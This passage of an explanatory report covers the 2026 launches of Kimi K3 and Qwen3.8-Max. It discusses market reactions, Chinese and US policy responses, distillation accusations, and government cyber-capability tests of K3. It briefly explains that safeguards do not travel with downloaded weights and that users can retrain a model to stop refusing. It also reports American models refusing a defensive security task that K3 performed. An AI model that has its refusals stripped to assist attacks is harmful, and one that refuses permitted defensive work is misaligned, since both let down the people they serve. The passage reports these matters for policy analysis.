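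Some of the rise may have had no particular cause. The shares had closed 2.14% lower in New York on Friday, so about half of Monday's gain there only made up for that loss. They were also volatile that month, so a one-point lead over similar companies was not unusual. They rose more than 11% on July 8, according to 东方财富网's *纳斯达克金龙中国指数收涨2.05% 阿里巴巴涨超11%* (2026), and fell 1.97% on July 21, losing almost half of Monday's gain, according to 第一财经's *热门中概股以跌为主，纳斯达克金龙中国指数收跌0.68%* (2026).

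The best guess is that the preview added about one or two points to the rise, mostly in the morning, when investors had little information about the model beyond Alibaba's own description.

### The larger rise on August 3

Alibaba's announcement of the finished model on August 3 is a useful comparison because this time the company published benchmark scores and Apple was not in the news. *Alibaba Unveils Its Largest AI Model Yet As China Closes The Gap* (2026) reports that the shares rose 4.5% in premarket trading in New York and 7% in Hong Kong. The Hong Kong shares closed at HK$125.20, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *Alibaba unveils Qwen3.8 Max, its most powerful AI model yet*.

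A 7% rise to HK$125.20 means the previous close was HK$117.0, almost exactly the July 20 close. The shares had therefore barely changed overall after two weeks of rises and falls.

Alibaba's shares probably rose more in Hong Kong than in New York partly because the Hong Kong price had not yet adjusted to Friday's trading in New York. *Alibaba Stock Gains After Unveiling Powerful New AI Model* (Raghunath, 2026) gives a New York price of about $127, up more than 4%, so the previous close there was about $122, equivalent to nearly HK$119 per Hong Kong share. About one and a half points of the 7% rise in Hong Kong may therefore have been a delayed response to Friday's trading.

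That still leaves more than five points, compared with 3.7% in July, though both figures include the market's overall movement. In July, Alibaba had already announced the model's size and promised open weights. If investors had fully believed its claim about the model's quality at that time, the August announcement should have moved the price less. The larger rise in August suggests that they had waited for scores.

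In the same article, Raghunath reports that Alibaba's shares had gained 30% in a month. More than half of that gain came before the Qwen3.8-Max preview, so the preview doesn't explain all of it. A price of $127 after a 30% gain implies a starting price of about $98, and the shares had already reached $115 before the preview.

### Z.ai and MiniMax after the Kimi K3 launch

Kimi K3's launch moved the shares of Moonshot's rivals much more than the Qwen preview moved Alibaba's. Z.ai's Hong Kong shares were down more than 20% in early afternoon trading on Friday, July 17, the first session after the launch. They fell another 19.56% on Monday, as 每日经济新闻's *港股收盘，恒生指数收涨2.36%* (2026) reported. MiniMax fell more than 10% that day.

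Investors had good reason to connect the falls with K3. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had been the strongest open model, and K3 clearly beat it in outside tests. The whole market also fell on Friday, but the Hang Seng index lost only 1.8%. The market rose on Monday, so it can't explain the second fall.

The two companies were under other pressure besides K3. According to a July 2 headline shown with 第一财经's *港股开盘丨恒指跌1.1% 阿里巴巴跌近3%* (2026), lock-ups at both would expire the following week. A lock-up bars early shareholders from selling for a fixed time after a company lists, and many shares often come onto the market when it ends. MiniMax's shares were already at their lowest price in more than three months. By July 20, Z.ai's shares had fallen over 60% from their peak, and probably more than half of that fall came before K3.

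Both shares rebounded on Tuesday. By the afternoon Z.ai was up 30.8% at HK$1,165 and MiniMax was up 14.8%, according to 信報's *港股走勢丨恒指午後續好淡角力 智譜稀宇科技大反彈*. The article connects the rebound with reports that China might tighten its export controls on AI models and chips, and that Z.ai had built a large data centre entirely with Chinese chips. Z.ai's price implies a Monday close of about HK$891 and a Friday close of about HK$1,107, so by Tuesday afternoon it had recovered all of Monday's loss but not all of Friday's. K3 was still as good as it had been on Monday, so the quick recovery suggests that Monday's fall was partly panic.

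### US technology shares

American technology shares also fell after the launch, Google's about twice as much as Nvidia's, but they had already been falling for weeks. 中金在线's *全球市场* describes a sell-off in chip shares that began in South Korea and spread to the United States and Europe within three weeks. It adds that bets against American shares were at or near record levels, which may have deepened the falls.

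K3 is a somewhat better explanation for the fall in Google's shares than the chip sell-off, which should have hurt Nvidia more than Google. Google sells access to its own models, and a cheaper rival could take customers from it. But a company's shares can fall for many reasons, and the sell-off makes it impossible to tell how much of the day's fall came from K3.

American investors hardly seemed to react to the Qwen preview. On July 20, Google rose more than 1%, Microsoft more than 2% and Nvidia slightly, while Oracle fell nearly 4%. The Nasdaq fell 0.05%, according to 中金在线. If investors had taken Alibaba's claim as further proof that American companies were losing their lead, Google and Microsoft would have been obvious shares to sell.

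### Moonshot's plans for a listing

Moonshot was still a private company, so investors could not buy its shares. On the day Z.ai's shares fell for the second time, Now財經台 reported that Moonshot intended to list in Hong Kong within six months, or by about January 2027.

The plan itself may have hurt Z.ai. At the beginning of July, Z.ai's market value was about $100 billion, more than three times the valuation at which Moonshot was raising money. Few listed Chinese companies mainly developed AI models, and this scarcity presumably supported Z.ai's share price. If Moonshot listed, investors could instead buy shares in the developer of a stronger model. Chinasoft International, a software company that had just signed a cooperation agreement with Moonshot, rose nearly 23% on the same day.

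Moonshot was not obviously cheap either, since a valuation of $30 billion was about 100 times its annual recurring revenue of $300 million in June. K3 could justify that price only if revenue grew very quickly, and the company was short of computing capacity. A listing would raise money for more capacity.

By early September, Moonshot had reportedly filed a confidential application to list in Hong Kong, consistent with the six-month plan. A confidential filing lets a company begin the exchange's review before it publishes its accounts, so investors still could not check how much revenue K3's popularity had generated.

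## How did Washington and Beijing respond?

President Xi Jinping endorsed open-source AI the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Officials in Washington discussed cutting off Chinese models and accused Moonshot of copying Claude, but had apparently banned neither K3 nor Qwen3.8-Max by early December 2026.

### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi opened the World AI Conference on July 17. In the official English version of his speech, *Full text* (2026), he asked countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". He also called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI "always under human control". He objected to "overstretching the national security concept", a criticism presumably aimed at American restrictions. He promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes over five years.

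Xi did not mention Moonshot or Alibaba. He also did not explain what should happen when openness and control conflict, as they do with open weights, which nobody can recall once downloaded.

Several China specialists commented on the speech in DigiChina's *Forum*. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies noted that the speech included Xi's first known mention of "loss of control" as a risk of AI specifically. She doubted that he meant quite what Western safety researchers mean by the term, because "control" in Chinese policy can also refer to political control or a preference for domestic technology. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group thought that Chinese officials had given low priority to the safety of general-purpose models while Chinese models lagged, and were now giving it more attention as the models approached the frontier.

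Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China took the speech to mean that Beijing wasn't ready to abandon open source, but she expected more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may release.

### Why does China allow these releases?

Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who had joined OpenAI, was surprised that the Chinese state still let companies publish models this good. In a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, he attributed about 75% of this to "strategic blindness", meaning that the leadership doesn't yet grasp how powerful AI may become. He attributed the rest to China's usual strategy of aggressive exports and to its shortage of chips for serving customers. Insofar as the chip shortage is the reason, open weights would be an unintended result of American export controls.

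Lambert thinks Chinese officials are following the risks closely, probably in more technical detail than the US government, and would step in if they measured a serious one. He infers that they haven't found one in current models. He also thinks they want people to adopt Chinese AI first and expect companies to profit later, as happened with cars and solar panels.

Mowshowitz's explanation falls between these two. He thinks China's leaders recognise that frontier models raise security concerns but know they are behind, so they let American companies lead, copy what works and gain influence by giving models away. He expects them to clamp down suddenly if they change their minds, as they did during Covid. Schaefer adds that cheap open models could make much of the world dependent on Chinese technology while the United States offers few alternatives.

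The chip shortage is the explanation for releasing open weights with the most direct evidence, since Moonshot ran out of capacity within three days of launch. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that limited computing power makes open weights more attractive to Chinese developers but doesn't fully explain why they release them. The shortage better explains why Moonshot wanted to publish its weights than why the government let it. It also fits Alibaba less well, because Alibaba has its own large cloud business.

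Ball and Lambert's main disagreement about the Chinese government is whether officials have overlooked the danger or judged it small. Xi's remarks on loss of control count slightly against Ball because they show that the leadership has at least heard the argument, but they don't show that anyone in Beijing assessed K3 before allowing its release. A Chinese model as capable as Claude Mythos would be a much better test of both explanations.

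### Safety tests of K3

Moonshot's launch post covered benchmarks and features, but Mowshowitz wrote that it "talks basically not at all about risks or mitigations". Moonshot also didn't submit K3 for the White House's 30-day review of new models. Ball wrote, "I guess the program really is voluntary," and wondered whether California or the European Union would try to apply their AI rules to Moonshot. Mowshowitz expected that neither would for now.

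On July 23, four days before Moonshot released the weights, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, published the hacking tests that placed K3 between GLM-5.2 and the best American models. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two of the tests.

In one test, the models had to build working attacks from 41 known flaws in the software that Chrome uses to run web code. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, with partial credit for intermediate steps. K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached it for about half of the flaws.

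In the other test, the models attacked a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The two institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. Real networks are usually harder to attack than the simulation, which had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

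K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the most those models could do, while the public versions have safeguards on. The results therefore compare capabilities fairly, but they may understate how useful K3 would be to a criminal, who can't simply switch off Fable 5's safeguards.

Publishing the weights weakens safeguards further. A developer can screen requests on its own servers, but that screening isn't part of the download, and users can retrain a downloaded model to stop it from refusing. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) therefore tested K3 both on Moonshot's servers, with the company's filter active, and on another company's servers without a filter.

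Biological risks received less attention. Mowshowitz was concerned that nobody seemed to run standard tests for them on open models, and he cited a user who reported that K3 had no biology safeguards.

There is even less public evidence on Qwen3.8-Max. As of early December, NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, publicly listed evaluations of K3 and Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 but not of any version of Qwen3.8.

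### Lambert and Mowshowitz on the risk

Mowshowitz put the chance that people would regret K3's release at about 10%, and the chance that it would prove a rather serious mistake at about 2%. He thought the most likely result was a modest increase in ordinary trouble. He doesn't derive these personal estimates from the tests.

He was much more worried about an open model as capable as Mythos. He argued that Mythos was in a different category because it could combine many skills and carry out large-scale attacks by itself. He expected an open model to reach that level by the end of 2026 unless the Chinese government intervened.

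Lambert disagrees about Mythos, and thinks the harm would have been "relatively minor" even if Anthropic had published the model's weights in July. He admits that this view is hard to defend, because there are few public tests of hacking ability and because he trusts many people at Anthropic. But he expects much stronger models to be dangerous, so he wants the best models to stay closed for several months before open ones catch up, to give people time to find and fix the weaknesses that the models expose.

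The two agree that K3 was tolerable and that a delay between closed and open models is valuable. The British and American results support them on K3, which was clearly not a second Mythos. But by the most convincing estimates of K3's lag, Lambert's buffer was only about four to six months in July, and many organisations take longer than that to replace old software.

Neither of them wanted a ban on open models. Lambert argues that attackers abroad would keep using Chinese models regardless of American law, while American defenders would have only closed models that refuse many security tasks. He also fears that a ban would lead governments to think they had dealt with the danger when they had only delayed it slightly. He would prefer a crash programme to build up independent testing, modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the US effort to develop Covid vaccines.

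David Sacks, an outside AI adviser to the White House, suggested that American models should do anything K3 can do. He pointed to a defensive security task that K3 had done and that Sol and Fable 5 had refused. Mowshowitz replied that a filter that has to catch nearly every dangerous request will inevitably block some harmless ones, but he agreed that Anthropic should make fewer mistakes.

Sacks is right that an American model's refusal protects nobody if K3 will do the task equally well. But K3 did much worse than the best American models in the government tests, so those models' refusals still mattered for plenty of dangerous tasks.

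### Dean Ball's economic objection

Ball didn't think K3 was dangerous enough for most people to notice. His main objection was economic. He called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", meaning they slow AI development by discouraging investment.

Suppose a closed model costs its developer $5 per million tokens to run and sells for $15. The other $10 can pay for research and attract investors. If a cloud company then offers an open model of similar quality for $8, the developer may have to match that price, which leaves only $3. Investors who expect this will put less money into the next model.

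Ball thought a world dominated by open models would probably end in "full AI communism". If nobody could earn back the cost of training a frontier model, the state would have to pay for it and provide AI as a public service. He said several self-described accelerationists had lobbied him while he was in government for a federally funded data centre costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, so that startups could train models at a subsidy and give them away.

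Lambert agrees that lower profits leave closed developers with less to reinvest, and that lower expected profits make it harder for them to raise money. But he considers this good for society, because cheap models spread through the economy faster, no single company gains too much power, and everyone has longer to prepare for the most powerful systems. He also doubts that the effect would be strong enough to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from becoming two of the world's most valuable companies. He thinks Ball is wrong about "communism".

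Mowshowitz points out that open releases also speed up development, since they let everyone build on the best published work. He mentions another reply, that large companies often fund free software, as Google does with Android, but he doubts such funding could cover the sums AI now requires.

K3 was a fairly weak example of the price pressure Ball described, since it was hardly cheaper per task than GPT-5.6 Sol. David Manheim, whom Mowshowitz quotes, explains that computing costs largely determine the price of running a model, so free weights can't make a very large model cheap. Ball's argument applies better to smaller, cheaper open models such as GLM-5.2.

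### The measures Washington considered

On July 20, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that in 2025 officials had considered four measures against Chinese models.

| Measure considered in 2025 | What it would have done |
| --- | --- |
| Adding several Chinese AI developers to the Commerce Department's Entity List | Effectively cut off American access without a licence |
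| A security advisory from the National Security Agency and the White House cyber office | Discouraged American companies from using the models |
| An executive order on hosting | Made companies that host Chinese models guarantee their security and pay for breaches |
| Commerce Department supply-chain rules | Used existing powers against Chinese open models |

Officials who feared that regulation would hold back innovation had stopped all four. Some of those officials, including the adviser Sriram Krishnan, had since left, and K3 gave supporters of restrictions a new argument. Axios relied on unnamed sources, and neither the White House nor the Commerce Department answered its questions.

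Mowshowitz called the hosting order a ban in practice, because few cloud companies would accept unlimited liability for someone else's model. Just Security, a law and policy journal, lists other ideas that officials floated in 2026, including emergency powers over commercial transactions, a ban on Chinese models in government systems, and warning letters from financial regulators.

Ball had predicted a milder course a few days before the Axios report. He expected the administration to create enough legal uncertainty that banks and other regulated companies would avoid Chinese models, without banning them. Sacks and others treated his prediction as a request from OpenAI for protection. On July 19, Sacks wrote that the leading closed developers "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition".

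Mowshowitz thinks that is a misreading, because Ball was predicting a policy and opposed a ban. But one of Axios' sources said that leading AI companies or their allies approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open models. If that source is right, Sacks had some reason for suspicion, even if he was wrong about Ball's post.

Some government bodies had already restricted Chinese AI for their own staff. Ball named Congress and six others, including the departments of energy and commerce. Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, replied that Congress had passed a law in 2026 covering only DeepSeek's models, with exceptions. Both claims can be true, because a department can set stricter rules for its employees than the law requires.

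### The open letter

On July 24, Nvidia, Microsoft, Palantir and other technology companies published an open letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". It had 25 signatories that day, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it in his first post on X (Lichtenberg, 2026). Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, but Anthropic had not signed by July 27 (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). The letter had 235 signatories by August 2 (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026).

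The companies asked policymakers to promote open-weight models to preserve America's technological lead. They also argued that closed models aren't automatically safe, because attackers can break into or misuse them. Many of the signatories had a commercial interest in this position. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Microsoft rents out computers to run them.

The letter did not mention China, as a second article in Just Security pointed out, so a company could sign it to support American open models without taking a position on K3 or Qwen. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman also avoided a direct statement when reporters asked him on July 23 about banning Chinese models, though he made clear that he didn't support a ban, according to Fortune (2026).

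### From open models to distillation

In the same week, the administration defended open models but threatened Moonshot. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, wrote that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation, but that covert, industrial-scale distillation was unacceptable. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the administration accused Moonshot of copying Fable this way. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" when Chinese companies' distillation amounted to theft.

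Distillation itself is routine. The administration objected to companies using fraudulent accounts and disguised requests to collect answers from American models, in violation of the developers' terms of service.

Kratsios had made a general accusation in April, and OpenAI and Anthropic had accused Moonshot by name before that, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The claim about K3 and Fable was new in July. OpenAI did not make a similar claim about its own models, and Brockman said it was too early to tell whether anyone had distilled the recent Chinese models from GPT.

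### Evidence that K3 learned from Claude

Users soon noticed that K3 sometimes called itself Claude. One user, typebulb, put the rate at one time in ten. Others saw that K3's reasoning followed Claude's patterns, such as ending with decisions about formatting. The researcher Jan Betley asked K3 how likely the AI bubble was to burst. Like Claude, it gave a lower probability when the question was about investing in Anthropic, which would be an odd preference for a Chinese model to develop independently.

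*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut et al., 2026), a larger study published in December, tested whether models could identify the source of short stories, news articles and opinion pieces generated by 34 other models from 11 developers. The best of these judges named the right developer for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for at most 35% of the texts from the other eight. They usually mistook K3 for Claude and the Qwen3.8 models for GPT.

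Desai and colleagues suggest distillation as a possible reason. The judges might also guess a famous developer when they are unsure, but that wouldn't explain why they linked K3 with one American company and Qwen with another. The two models probably learned their styles from different sources.

This doesn't prove that Moonshot broke any rules. The web contains a lot of text written by Claude, some of it labelled as such, so a model could pick up both Claude's style and its name from ordinary web pages. But that is a weaker explanation for the habits in K3's reasoning, because most people publish Claude's answers without its reasoning. Together, the observations make it likely that Moonshot trained K3 on material from Claude, perhaps a good deal of it.

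### How much did distillation help?

It is much harder to tell how much of K3's ability came from that material. Lambert thinks distillation contributed "at most to a relatively small degree", because Moonshot had solved many of the same engineering problems as OpenAI and Anthropic. Ball, whose employer had a strong reason to complain, also thought distillation couldn't explain away K3's performance. Mowshowitz thinks distillation clearly contributed but was "nothing close to the whole story", and that it helped mostly in the later stages of training.

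The dates support the view that Fable in particular played a limited part. Because of the suspension in June, the public could use Fable 5 for only about 18 days before K3's launch. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers only at the end of K3's training. It would have had much more time to collect answers from older Claude models.

Collecting them would also have been cheap, since a billion output tokens cost $50,000 at Fable's price. Moonshot could easily afford that even for a small improvement, so signs of distillation don't show that the company depended on it.

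The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain K3's weak results in the government hacking tests. If Claude refuses to help with attacks, a model trained on its answers will have few examples of attacks to learn from. This may be part of the reason, but K3 was also far behind in advanced mathematics, which Claude doesn't refuse to help with. A general weakness on hard problems would explain both results.

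### The September advisory and China's answer

On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cyber defence agency CISA formally accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. They named Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies described which American models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests.

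Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports the agencies' claim that the companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as saying that these campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy for developing AI.

The number of tokens shows that the companies considered the answers useful, but not how much the answers improved their models. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the American answers, which only the Chinese companies could do for K3 or Qwen3.8-Max. For K3, the phrase "the core" is hard to reconcile with the architecture and training work that Moonshot published.

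China had answered the accusation against Moonshot six weeks earlier, on July 27. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), its Ministry of Commerce said that the American claims "lack any actual evidence" and applied a double standard. It pointed to the very short interval between American and Chinese releases and to Chinese strength in fields such as front-end coding. It also said that many American companies, which it did not name, had distilled Chinese models, and it promised "all measures necessary" against actions that seriously harmed Chinese interests.

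The argument about timing somewhat weakens the claim that Moonshot copied Fable, but not the claim that it used older Claude models. The ministry's two main defences are also in tension, because it denied that the Chinese companies had relied on distillation while arguing that distillation was a normal practice.

Unauthorised distillation would be difficult to stop. Chan told PBS that finding it among the huge number of legitimate requests was like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack", though he thought American companies could do better by sharing information.

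### What Washington had done by December

In August, the White House settled on a framework for cooperating with AI developers before they release powerful models, but did not plan to publish the text. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework explicitly did not restrict open models after their release, and that officials were still negotiating separately over the use of Chinese models.

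The advisory followed in September, warning about the models but not banning them. A broad ban would also have affected American products. PBS reported that the company behind the coding tool Cursor had acknowledged basing a new product on a Moonshot model. The second Just Security article rejected both a ban and inaction. It called for more evidence to help the government and companies manage the risks, and for direct American action to weaken China's AI developers.

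Moonshot and Alibaba apparently remained off the Entity List, and private US companies could still download K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. Ball's prediction had so far been the closest. Officials had issued warnings that might make cautious companies avoid Chinese models, but they had not imposed a general ban.
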